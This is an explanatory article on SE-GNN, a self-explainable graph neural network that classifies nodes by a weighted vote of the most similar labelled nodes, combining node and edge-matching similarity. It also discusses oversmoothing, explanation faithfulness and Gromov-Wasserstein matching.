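# Nearest labelled nodes as predictor and explanation in graph learning

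## Node classification, nearest-neighbour prediction and explanation

Node classification is the task of predicting the classes of linked items. The usual example is a citation network, where the items are scientific papers, the links are citations, and a paper's class is its topic. If a paper's topic is unknown, a program can find the papers with known topics that are most similar to it in wording and in the pattern of citations around them, then assign the topic that most of them share. To explain the prediction, the program can show those papers.

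Most graph neural networks compute a node's class from the node and its surroundings, without giving examples to support the prediction. *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2021) introduces SE-GNN, which combines two older ideas, the graph neural network and the nearest-neighbour vote. It classifies a node by its resemblance to labelled nodes and presents those nodes as the explanation.

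### Graphs in which few nodes have labels

A graph with node features consists of a set of nodes $\mathcal{V}$, a set of edges $\mathcal{E}$ that each join two nodes, and a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ with one row of features per node. Two nodes are adjacent if an edge joins them. The adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$ stores the edges, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are adjacent and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise.

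Cora, a citation network that researchers often use as a test case, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics. Each paper has 1,433 features that record the words in it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier on Cora with 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in total, or about 5% of the papers. This is semi-supervised learning, because training used the words and citations of all the papers but the topics of only a few. It is also transductive, which means that the test nodes are in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the model has to handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training.

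Citations help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. In Cora, 81% of the edges join two papers of the same class, according to Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*. This tendency is called homophily, and how much the edges help depends on it. Tanis and colleagues trained several models with labels for only 1% of the nodes. On seven graphs with high homophily, a graph convolutional network averaged 72.6% accuracy, against 46.5% for a plain network that ignores the edges. On six graphs where linked nodes usually differ in class, the plain network was slightly more accurate, at 33.9% against 31.0%.

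Cora is useful for illustration but rather poor for ranking models. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that researchers now consider citation networks like Cora too small to tell good models apart, since a carefully tuned simple model performs about as well as elaborate ones.

### Message passing and embeddings

A graph neural network uses the edges through message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides each layer of such a network into three steps. The layer first computes a message for each pair of linked nodes from the two nodes' current vectors. It then combines all the messages arriving at a node into one, for example by summing or averaging them. Finally, it merges this combined message with the node's own vector to produce the node's new vector.

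Kipf and Welling's graph convolution layer does all of this in one line:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}\;\mathbf{h}_j^{(l)}\,\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for node $i$ entering layer $l$, and $\mathbf{h}_i^{(0)}$ contains the node's input features. The layer gives every node an extra edge to itself, so that a node's own vector contributes to its next one. The index $j$ therefore runs over node $i$ itself and the nodes adjacent to it, and $\tilde{d}$ is the number of edges at a node, including the extra one. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$, which all nodes share. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For all nodes at once, the layer computes $\sigma(\hat{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{H}^{(l)}\,\mathbf{W}^{(l)})$, where each row of $\mathbf{H}^{(l)}$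 is one node's vector and the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$ contains the fractions from the sum.

In words: take a weighted sum of the vectors at the node and next to it, transform the sum with the learned weights, and apply $\sigma$. Say a paper has three citation links, so that its count is 4. Its own vector enters with weight 1/4. An adjacent paper with eight links (count 9) enters with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 1/6$, and a famous one with 99 links (count 100) with only 1/20. The normalisation keeps heavily cited papers from swamping everything they touch.

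Kipf and Welling stack two of these layers. The second produces one number per topic, and a softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct topic, and it counts errors on the labelled nodes alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}_L} \ln \hat{y}_{i,c(i)}$$

where $\mathcal{V}_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $\hat{y}_{i,c(i)}$ is the probability the model gives to node $i$'s true class. The unlabelled papers still have an influence, because their words flow along the citations into the vectors of labelled ones.

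A node's embedding is the vector that a trained network assigns to it. Nodes with similar features and similar surroundings tend to get similar embeddings. Each layer lets an embedding draw on nodes one step further away, so after two layers it can draw on everything up to two citations away. A node's local graph consists of the node, all nodes within $n$ steps of it, and the edges among them. Adding layers also repeats the averaging, which makes the embeddings of linked nodes increasingly similar, an effect called oversmoothing. In the experiments of Tanis and colleagues on high-homophily graphs with few labels, accuracy peaked mildly at around four to six layers and then fell. Oversmoothing is a particular problem for methods that compare embeddings.

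When a network of this kind classifies a paper, it uses only features from the paper's local graph. The 140 labelled papers influenced the weights, but most of them have no other effect on the result.

### Voting by the nearest examples

K-nearest-neighbour classification uses the labelled examples directly when it makes a prediction. To classify a new item, it measures the distance from that item to every labelled example, takes the $k$ closest, and returns their most common class. With $k = 5$, a paper whose five closest labelled papers include four on reinforcement learning is classified as reinforcement learning. A common refinement gives closer examples more weight.

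The nearest-neighbour rule needs no training. Its accuracy depends on the distance measure, and distances between raw features often work poorly. Two papers on the same topic, for example, may share fewer words than two papers on different topics. Learned embeddings are the obvious replacement for raw features because training has already shaped them to separate the classes.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, worked this out for image classifiers. They credit Caruana and colleagues with the earlier suggestion that comparing a network's internal representations could find the training examples that best explain a prediction. Their own method compares representations at every layer. It starts from an ordinary trained network and stores the output of each layer for each training image. For a new image it finds, layer by layer, the $k$ training images with the closest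 outputs, and collects their labels. It then scores each candidate class $j$ by counting disagreement:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of labels found at layer $\lambda$. A low score means that the images closest to $x$ mostly belong to class $j$, all the way through the network.

To judge whether a score is low, the method computes the same score for held-out images with known labels. The support for class $j$ is the share of those images that score at least as high as $x$ does for $j$. The method predicts the class with the most support, and Papernot and McDaniel call that support the prediction's credibility. They also report a confidence, which is one minus the support for the second-ranked class.

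With $k = 75$, the vote was about as accurate as the plain network: 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. The two differed more on images unlike anything in training, where the vote's credibility fell below 10% while the plain network's confidence was still 20% to 50%. Papernot and McDaniel also proposed using the retrieved images as the explanation, because a person can look at an image but not at a layer of activations.

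Dai and Wang apply this method to graphs as a baseline for their own model. They train a graph convolutional network in the usual way, take the embeddings from its final layer, and classify each node by a vote among the nearest labelled nodes, with closer nodes counting for more.

The nearest labelled nodes of a target node (the node whose class is in question) are the labelled nodes most similar to it, not those adjacent to it, although papers on graph neural networks routinely call adjacent nodes "neighbours". The nearest labelled nodes can lie anywhere in the graph, even where no path connects them to the target. In Cora, most of them cannot be adjacent to it, because a paper has about four citation links on average and only one paper in nineteen has a label. If labelled papers have about as many links as the rest, roughly four papers in five have no adjacent labelled paper, let alone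 five for a vote. Nearest and adjacent nodes do overlap somewhat, because message passing mixes the features of adjacent nodes and so pulls their embeddings together.

### Explanations made afterwards and explanations built in

The usual explanation of a graph network's prediction is a small subgraph, the part of the target's surroundings that mattered most, rather than a set of similar examples. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, finds this subgraph with a mask. Given a trained network and one of its predictions, it assigns each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the edge's effect. It adjusts these weights by gradient descent to keep the predicted class the same while suppressing as much of the graph as possible, then removes the edges with low weights. A second mask does the same for features. In the paper's illustration, a network predicts that a person will take up basketball,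 and the remaining subgraph is one part of the person's social circle, where many friends enjoy ball games.

GNNExplainer has to repeat this optimisation for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which instead trains one small network on many predictions at once. For node classification, that network takes the embeddings of an edge's two ends and of the target node, and returns the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. PGExplainer can then explain new nodes without retraining, but it selects only edges, not features.

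GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are post-hoc methods, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the model has been trained. A self-explainable model produces the explanation while making the prediction. The two kinds differ in whether the prediction depends on what is shown as its explanation. A network makes the same predictions without GNNExplainer, whereas a nearest-neighbour vote can't make any without its labelled nodes. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes post-hoc explainers as working without access to the model's internal parameters. That definition is too strict, since PGExplainer reads embeddings from inside the network and GNNExplainer needs gradients through it.

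Dai and Wang argue for self-explainable models because a post-hoc explanation does not come directly from the model and may misrepresent it. The concern is reasonable, but a built-in explanation may also misrepresent the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified. Their example is attention, the weights by which some networks focus on parts of their input. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation until later studies cast doubt on that use. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, cite findings that explanations from two families of self-explainable graph models may be unfaithful. One family compares inputs with prototypes (learned representatives of a class), and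 the other extracts a subgraph and classifies from that.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. They describe a system that learns to write justifications by imitating human-written ones. Its texts may read well, but nothing ties them to the model's reasoning. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that this is how the model reached the prediction.

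Explanations that use similar examples are unusually prone to this confusion. A reader who is shown five papers on reinforcement learning as the reason for classifying a sixth under reinforcement learning will probably accept the explanation, regardless of how the network made its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who rate explanations are rating plausibility, since they would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model reached its prediction. Answer keys written by people have a similar problem, because they record what a model should have used. Graph researchers often rely on such keys. They plant a known pattern in an artificial graph, make the labels depend on it, and score an explanation by how much of the pattern it recovers. If a model reached the right label some other way, a faithful explanation could fail this test.

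Faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. Researchers therefore use proxies such as erasure, which involves deleting the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

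### Two claims in one explanation

An explanation by nearest labelled nodes contains two claims, and Dai and Wang give a sample sentence for each. The first is that the target belongs to a class because most of its $K$ nearest labelled nodes do. The second is that the target resembles one of those nodes because their local graphs are similar, with a particular part of one matching a particular part of the other.

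Anyone with the list of nearest labelled nodes can check the predicted label by counting, but the list doesn't explain why those papers were chosen over others. The method is borrowed from image classifiers, where a person can see how two images are alike by comparing them side by side. This doesn't work for two nodes deep inside a citation network, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings is a single number that combines wording and citations. Dai and Wang object to the simple version because it retrieves nodes without identifying what makes them similar. SE-GNN therefore scores the similarity of the two nodes and the similarity of their surroundings separately, and computes the second score by matching individual edges.

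## Scoring similarity by features and local structure

SE-GNN ranks the labelled nodes by a weighted sum of two scores, node similarity and structure similarity. Both scores depend on the same embeddings, which the model's encoder produces.

### The encoder

The encoder of Dai and Wang first passes each node's features through a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. It then applies a single graph convolution:

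$$\mathbf{H}^m = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{X}), \qquad \mathbf{H} = \sigma\left(\hat{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{H}^m\,\mathbf{W}\right) + \mathbf{H}^m$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from Kipf and Welling's layer. Each row of $\mathbf{H}^m$ depends only on the features of one node. The convolution mixes in the vectors of adjacent nodes. The final term is a residual connection, which adds the node's own vector back unchanged so that the convolution adjusts this vector instead of replacing it. In the experiments, the perceptron has two layers and the hidden vectors have 64 entries.

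Node similarity compares the resulting embedding $\mathbf{h}_t$ of the target $v_t$ with the embedding $\mathbf{h}_l$ of a labelled node $v_l$:

$$s^n(v_t, v_l) = \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{h}_l)$$

The function sim can be cosine similarity or a measure based on distance. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training adjusts the encoder so that labelled nodes of the same class have high similarity to each other.

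### Why there is only one graph convolution

Dai and Wang avoid a deeper graph network partly because oversmoothing could give very different pairs of nodes almost the same similarity score. They also want node similarity to stay interpretable, and a deep network would mix a lot of structural information into the embeddings, when structure is meant to be scored separately.

Oversmoothing was a standard worry in 2021. Nobody disputes that plain graph convolutional networks get worse with depth, but researchers have since disputed whether oversmoothing is the cause. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tested such a network on Cora and found that it was 77.1% accurate with two layers, 74.3% with four and 36.0% with eight. They also tested GCNII, a network that resists oversmoothing by feeding the initial embedding back in at every layer. Its accuracy on Cora was 76.3% with both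 two and 64 layers, so preventing the collapse gained nothing over a shallow network. They suspect that the information relevant to a node's class mostly lies close to the node, and that extra layers bring in nodes of little use. On two other datasets, accuracy fell before the embeddings had become alike, which fits this explanation better than oversmoothing.

*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that embeddings in deep graph networks become alike because they shrink towards zero, a familiar fault of deep networks of every kind that also leaves training with almost no gradient to follow. Park and colleagues separated 128-layer networks into three operations: averaging over adjacent nodes, multiplication by weights, and the nonlinear function. The embeddings became alike about as fast without the averaging as before, but much more slowly with the averaging alone.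 Residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, allowed Park and colleagues to train graph convolutional networks of up to 1,024 layers with stable accuracy, though few layers still worked best on many datasets.

The role of oversmoothing in limiting depth isn't settled. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) argues that deep graph networks are hard to train mainly because the error signals passing backwards through the layers also get smoothed. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) still treats oversmoothing as a real obstacle to depth, and reports consistent accuracy gains from mitigating it, including on graphs where distant nodes matter.

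Most of this debate is about classification accuracy, but SE-GNN also needs embeddings that distinguish between nodes of the same class. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, point out that a classifier only needs the classes to remain separable. Smoothing can even help with that, if the nodes of each class first collapse to their own point. If this happened in SE-GNN, every labelled paper on reinforcement learning would be equally similar to the target. The predicted topic would be right, but the choice of which five papers to show as the explanation would be arbitrary.

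Dai and Wang tested GCN-K, their nearest-neighbour baseline built on an ordinary graph convolutional network, on Syn-Cora, an artificial citation network that contains noisy copies of the same local graphs, so the correct pairs of edges are known. GCN-K classified 94.8% of the nodes correctly but matched only 25.1% of the edges correctly, compared with 97.7% and 81.1% for SE-GNN. Dai and Wang attribute the poor matching to oversmoothing. That may have contributed, but SE-GNN was also trained with an objective specifically for edge embeddings and GCN-K was not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of oversmoothing.

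The choice of oversmoothing measure also matters here. Dirichlet energy, a common measure, sums the squared differences between the embeddings of adjacent nodes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica note that doubling a network's weights can make this measure grow instead of collapse without changing accuracy. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) proposes measuring the rank of the embedding matrix instead, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. For SE-GNN with cosine similarity, the relevant quantity is the angle between embeddings. In some of the trained networks that Kormann and colleagues examined, these angles seemed to shrink while the embeddings grew longer. Cosine similarity is a fixed function, so it can't learn to magnify small differences in angle as a classifier's trained final layer can.

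Still, oversmoothing is a weak reason to use one convolution instead of two. The plain network did best on Cora with two layers, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, prove that residual connections like those already in SE-GNN reduce or prevent oversmoothing under a broad range of conditions. Dai and Wang did not try other depths. Their aim of keeping structure out of node similarity is a better reason for a shallow encoder, though even one convolution brings some structure into the comparison.

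### Matching edges

Structure similarity starts from a vector for each edge. Dai and Wang allow any function that combines the embeddings of the edge's two ends, and in practice take the average:

$$\mathbf{e}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{h}_j}{2}$$

The model then collects the edges in the target's local graph, which in all the experiments extends two steps from the node, and does the same for the labelled node. For each edge $e$ around the target, it finds the most similar edge $m(e)$ around the labelled node:

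$$m(e) = \underset{e' \in E_l}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}')$$

where $E_l$ is the set of edges in the labelled node's local graph, and bold letters stand for the vectors of the edges. The list of all pairs $(e, m(e))$ is the edge matching. Structure similarity is the average similarity of the pairs:

$$s^e(v_t, v_l) = \frac{1}{|E_t|}\sum_{e \in E_t}\; \max_{e' \in E_l}\; \mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}')$$

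where $E_t$ is the set of edges in the target's local graph and $|E_t|$ is their number.

In a citation network, an edge's vector roughly describes the topics of the two papers it connects. If a citation near the target paper connects a paper on robot control and one on reward functions, the model matches it to the most similar citation near the labelled paper. A person can then inspect each pair of matched citations.

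Matching also lets a shallow encoder use more of the graph. Each node embedding contains information from one step away, and the edges of the local graph reach nodes two steps from the target, so structure similarity draws on features up to three steps away. This wider range seems to matter, since a variant that matched only one-step local graphs did markedly worse on both Syn-Cora and Pubmed, a citation network with about 19,000 papers.

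The drawback is that the model must compare every edge around the target with every edge around every labelled node. With 140 labelled papers and 40 edges in each local graph, classifying one paper takes 40 × 40 × 140 = 224,000 comparisons of 64-entry vectors.

### Combining the two scores

For each labelled node, SE-GNN adds up the two scores with weights that sum to one:

$$s = \lambda\, s^n + (1 - \lambda)\, s^e$$

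The result $s$ is the overall similarity. Dai and Wang set $\lambda = 0.5$ for every dataset.

A constructed example shows what the second term can do. The target's local graph has three edges, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Of the four labelled nodes, $a$ and $b$ belong to class X, and $c$ and $d$ to class Y. Each edge column gives the similarity between that target edge and its best match around the labelled node.

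| Labelled node | Class | Node similarity | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | Structure similarity | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| $b$ | X | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| $c$ | Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| $d$ | Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

For $b$, the structure similarity is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7, and the overall similarity is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Node similarity alone, which is the closest the model comes to comparing features, ranks the labelled nodes $a$, $c$, $b$, $d$. Adding structure similarity moves $b$ above $c$, because the edges around $b$ match the target's edges much better than those around $c$ do. Since $b$ and $c$ belong to different classes, the swap could change the prediction.

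The swap depends on $\lambda$. The overall scores of $b$ and $c$ are equal at $\lambda = 0.6$, and above that value $c$ comes second again. Below 0.25, $b$ also overtakes $a$. Dai and Wang did not report results for other values of $\lambda$, so it is unclear how often real predictions are this sensitive to it.

Even with equal weights, one score can influence the ranking more than the other, because only differences between labelled nodes affect the ranking. Structure similarity is an average of best matches, which tend to be high when there are many edges to choose from. If structure similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 across the labelled nodes while node similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, node similarity would decide nearly the whole ranking at $\lambda = 0.5$.

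### What the two scores have in common

The equations do not cleanly separate the contributions of node and structure similarity to the overall score, although Dai and Wang suggest reading $s^n$ and $s^e$ as those contributions. Under their reading, $a$ in the example was retrieved mostly for its features and $b$ mostly for its structure.

Node similarity depends partly on structure because of the graph convolution. Two papers with identical words but different citations have the same row in $\mathbf{H}^m$ but usually different rows in $\mathbf{H}$, so their node similarity is usually below its maximum. Structure similarity depends partly on features, because an edge embedding is an average of two node embeddings. Two papers whose citation patterns have exactly the same shape can have low structure similarity if one is surrounded by papers on genetics and the other by papers on robotics.

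Structure similarity can even depend on features alone. Suppose a graph consists of a triangle and a separate ring of six nodes, and all nodes have the same features. Every node has two edges, so the convolution gives all nodes the same embedding, and all edges get the same embedding too. Both scores then reach their maximum when a node on the triangle is compared with a node on the ring. SE-GNN therefore cannot tell the two local graphs apart, even though they have different shapes.

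A similar situation arose in the experiments on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with house-shaped patterns attached to it. Its nodes have no features, so Dai and Wang used the number of edges at each node and the number of triangles it belongs to. These numbers would distinguish the triangle from the ring. They describe the graph's structure, but they enter the model as features.

The model could have computed a purely feature-based score by comparing the rows of $\mathbf{H}^m$ before the convolution. A purely structural score would need edge descriptions that leave out the words. A high $s^n$ with a low $s^e$ means that the two nodes and their immediate surroundings look alike but their wider surroundings do not. This is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether the wording or the citations made the difference.

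### What the matching leaves out

Each target edge is matched to the most similar edge around the labelled node independently of the others, so several target edges can have the same match. Suppose the target has five edges, all between papers on reinforcement learning, and the labelled node has ten, only one of which is between such papers. All five target edges match that one edge. If the similarity is perfect, structure similarity is 1, and the labelled node's other nine edges do not affect it.

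Structure similarity is asymmetric, so swapping the roles of the two nodes changes the score. If the nine unrelated edges have best matches of 0.2 around the target, the average after the swap is (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.28. The score measures how much of the target's surroundings has a counterpart near the labelled node, but not the reverse. This favours labelled nodes with large and varied local graphs because, with the embeddings held fixed, an extra edge around a labelled node can raise its score but never lower it.

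The asymmetry has some merit, since the target is the node that needs explaining. It also allows a small local graph to be compared with a large one without a penalty for the difference in size, and provides some protection against spurious edges. Dai and Wang attribute SE-GNN's robustness to such edges partly to their low similarity scores, which they say exclude them from the structure similarity. This is right for spurious edges around a labelled node, which are unlikely to be the best match for any target edge. Spurious edges around the target, however, remain in the average and lower the score of every labelled node. If they lower all the scores by about the same amount, the ranking is affected less than the scores are.

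Every edge in the target's local graph has the same weight in the average, however far it is from the target. If the target is a paper with three citation links, one of them to a famous paper with 100 links, its local graph contains at least 102 edges, and only three of them touch the target. The score then mainly describes the famous paper's surroundings, and other papers that cite it will have largely the same edges.

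Averaging the embeddings of an edge's two nodes also loses information. If a single number described each paper, from 0 for pure theory to 1 for pure application, a citation between a 0 and a 1 would have the same embedding as one between two papers at 0.5. Dai and Wang used the average, though their framework allows other ways to combine the two nodes.

Finally, the matching ignores how the edges connect. Two edges that share a node in the target's local graph can match two that are far apart in the labelled node's local graph, and an edge touching the target can match one on the boundary of the other graph. The embeddings limit this somewhat, because each reflects its edge's immediate surroundings, but a list of well-matched edges may still suggest a shared pattern when the two graphs only contain similar pieces arranged differently.

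### Matching everything jointly

A stricter comparison makes each pairing depend on all the others. The fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance does this for graphs with node features. Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, define it as

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big( (1-\alpha)\, d(a_i, b_j)^q + \alpha\, \big|C_1(i,k) - C_2(j,l)\big|^q \Big)\, \pi_{ij}\, \pi_{kl}$$

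Each node has a weight, and the weights in each graph add up to one. The coupling $\pi$ sets how much of the weight of node $i$ in the first graph goes to node $j$ in the second, and it must use all the weight in both graphs. The first term in the brackets is the difference between the features $a_i$ and $b_j$ of paired nodes, and the exponent $q$ sets how heavily large differences count. The second term compares distances within the two graphs. If $i$ is paired with $j$ and $k$ with $l$, any difference between the distance from $i$ to $k$ in the first graph and the distance from $j$ to $l$ in the second adds to the total. The distance within a graph is typically the number of steps on the shortest path.

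The fused distance removes several faults of edge matching. In the example with ten edges, the nodes at the ends of the nine unrelated edges would also have to be paired, which would add to the distance. The triangle and the ring would no longer count as identical, because some nodes of the ring are more than one step apart and no nodes of the triangle are. With equal node weights and shortest-path distances, the fused distance is zero only if the nodes of the two graphs correspond one to one, with the same features and the same distances between them.

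Features and structure also have separate terms, weighted by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ only the features count, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the distances within each graph count. Vayer and colleagues show why both are needed with two small trees whose nodes are red or blue. Matching by colour alone or by shape alone doesn't distinguish the trees, but a single matching that has to respect both does.

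Hohmeier, Fraiman and Moosmüller (2026), in *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space*, used the distance in a nearest-neighbour vote to classify whole graphs rather than nodes. On three collections of molecules and proteins with node features, the vote was 87.0%, 80.3% and 74.8% accurate, compared with 82.5%, 78.2% and 59.6% for a graph convolutional network. They tuned $\alpha$ for each collection. The best value was 0.9 on the first and 0.0 on the other two, so the structural term did not help there. Vayer and colleagues tested a different classifier on the same three collections, among others, and their tuning consistently chose values strictly between 0 and 1. The right balance evidently varies with the data and the method, so Dai and Wang's fixed $\lambda$ looks rather arbitrary.

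Features and structure are hard to separate in COX-2, one of the two collections on which features alone did best. Its node features are the atoms' positions in three-dimensional space, so setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the bonds from the comparison but leaves much of the molecule's shape.

Joint matching is harder to compute. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, prove that finding the purely structural distance ($\alpha = 1$) is NP-hard, even for two simple graphs with the same number of nodes, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Others had often claimed NP-hardness without a correct proof. Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, gives a more elementary proof for the version with squared differences. It shows that a fast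 method for computing this distance would also decide whether a graph has a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start, a classic hard problem.

In practice, programs compute approximations. The method of Vayer and colleagues improves a coupling step by step until no small change makes it better, so it may miss the best one. Soh notes that the usual solvers share this limitation, and that a family of methods requiring more computation often finds the true optimum and can certify it. The approximate methods are fast enough for small graphs. Hohmeier and colleagues needed about 11 minutes on a laptop to classify 1,500 graphs of film casts, averaging 13 nodes each, by structure alone. They still describe efficiency as a key issue, especially when $\alpha$ needs tuning. Using these methods inside SE-GNN would take more computation, because training changes the embeddings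 at every step and the model would have to redo its matchings each time.

The fused distance would also need adapting, because it compares whole graphs and gives no special role to a central node. One could require the target to be paired with the labelled node, or give the two of them extra weight. An approximate coupling is also slightly awkward as an explanation, since the solver may return a different one from another starting point. SE-GNN's matching is cruder but exact, because anyone with the embeddings can check that a matched edge is the most similar one available without looking at the other pairs.

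## Choosing the nearest labelled nodes, voting and training

After computing an overall similarity for every labelled node, SE-GNN keeps the $K$ nodes with the highest similarity. These nodes vote on the prediction and also form the explanation shown to the reader.

### The weighted vote

Dai and Wang give more similar nodes more weight. If $s_i$ is the overall similarity between the target and the $i$-th retrieved node, and $\mathbf{y}_i$ is that node's label, written as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, then

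$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\,\mathbf{y}_i$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to one, so the entries of $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t$ do too. Each entry is the total weight of the retrieved nodes in one class, and the model predicts the class with the largest total. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the weight goes to the most similar nodes.

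In the previous section's constructed example, setting $K = 3$ excludes node $d$, whose overall similarity is only 0.20, and the other three nodes vote.

| Labelled node | Class | Overall similarity | Weight at $\tau = 1$ | Weight at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | X | 0.75 | 0.362 | 0.629 |
| $b$ | X | 0.65 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| $c$ | Y | 0.60 | 0.311 | 0.140 |

Class X wins with 0.689 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.860 at $\tau = 0.1$. Counting the votes equally would give it two out of three, or 0.667, so the similarities hardly matter at $\tau = 1$.

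The temperature can also change the winner. If $b$ belonged to class Y, Y would win by 0.638 to 0.362 at $\tau = 1$, because it would have two of the three nodes. At $\tau = 0.1$, the single node $a$ would outvote the other two by 0.629 to 0.371. Both votes use the same nodes with the same similarities, so a reader who sees only the list can't tell which class won.

### A temperature of 1

Dai and Wang set $\tau$ to 1 in all their experiments. With cosine similarity, this limits the influence of any one node. The overall similarity is a weighted average of cosines, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the similarities of two nodes can differ by at most 2. The ratio of their weights is then at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the embeddings contain no negative numbers, the cosines can't be negative either, and the limit drops to $e$, about 2.7.

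The retrieved nodes' similarities will usually be much closer together than that, since these nodes are the top of a ranking. If the best has a similarity of 0.9 and the last 0.6, the best gets only 1.35 times the weight of the last. In practice this is almost the same as an unweighted vote, and the weights matter mainly when two classes are nearly tied.

All this depends on the similarity being a cosine, but Dai and Wang do not specify whether they used cosine similarity or a distance-based measure. Negative squared distance, for example, has no lower limit, so the encoder could learn longer embeddings, which would spread the similarities out and sharpen the vote even at $\tau = 1$.

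A flat vote also makes the output a poor guide to the model's certainty. Suppose 20 retrieved papers share the target's topic and each have a similarity of 0.9, while 30 on other topics each have 0.3. The model has separated the topics perfectly, but the correct topic gets only 55% of the weight at $\tau = 1$, compared with 99.6% at $\tau = 0.1$.

### How many labelled nodes there are to retrieve

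Dai and Wang chose $K$ from 25, 40 and 50 by accuracy on a validation set. They do not report which value they selected for each dataset. Whether these values are large depends on the number of labelled nodes.

For Cora and Pubmed, they used the standard splits, a convention that goes back to *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016), which drew 20 labelled papers per class at random and 1,000 papers for testing. *Adversarial Erasing with Pruned Elements* (2023) lists the resulting totals as 140 labelled papers for Cora, 120 for Citeseer (a third citation network) and 60 for Pubmed.

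The accuracy figures support this reading for Pubmed. Dai and Wang's ordinary graph convolutional network reached 78.4%. The same kind of network reached 87.2% in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which used 10% of the nodes, or nearly 2,000 papers, for training. The gap of nearly nine points is hard to explain if both networks had the same number of labels.

Some Citeseer papers have no citation links, which leaves SE-GNN with no edges to match, so Dai and Wang kept only the largest connected part of the graph, which has 2,110 papers. They took this step from *Graph Structure Learning*, and their baseline scores nearly match that paper's (71.9% and 73.3%, against 72.0% and 73.3%). They probably also used its 10% split, which would give them 211 labelled papers, about 35 per class.

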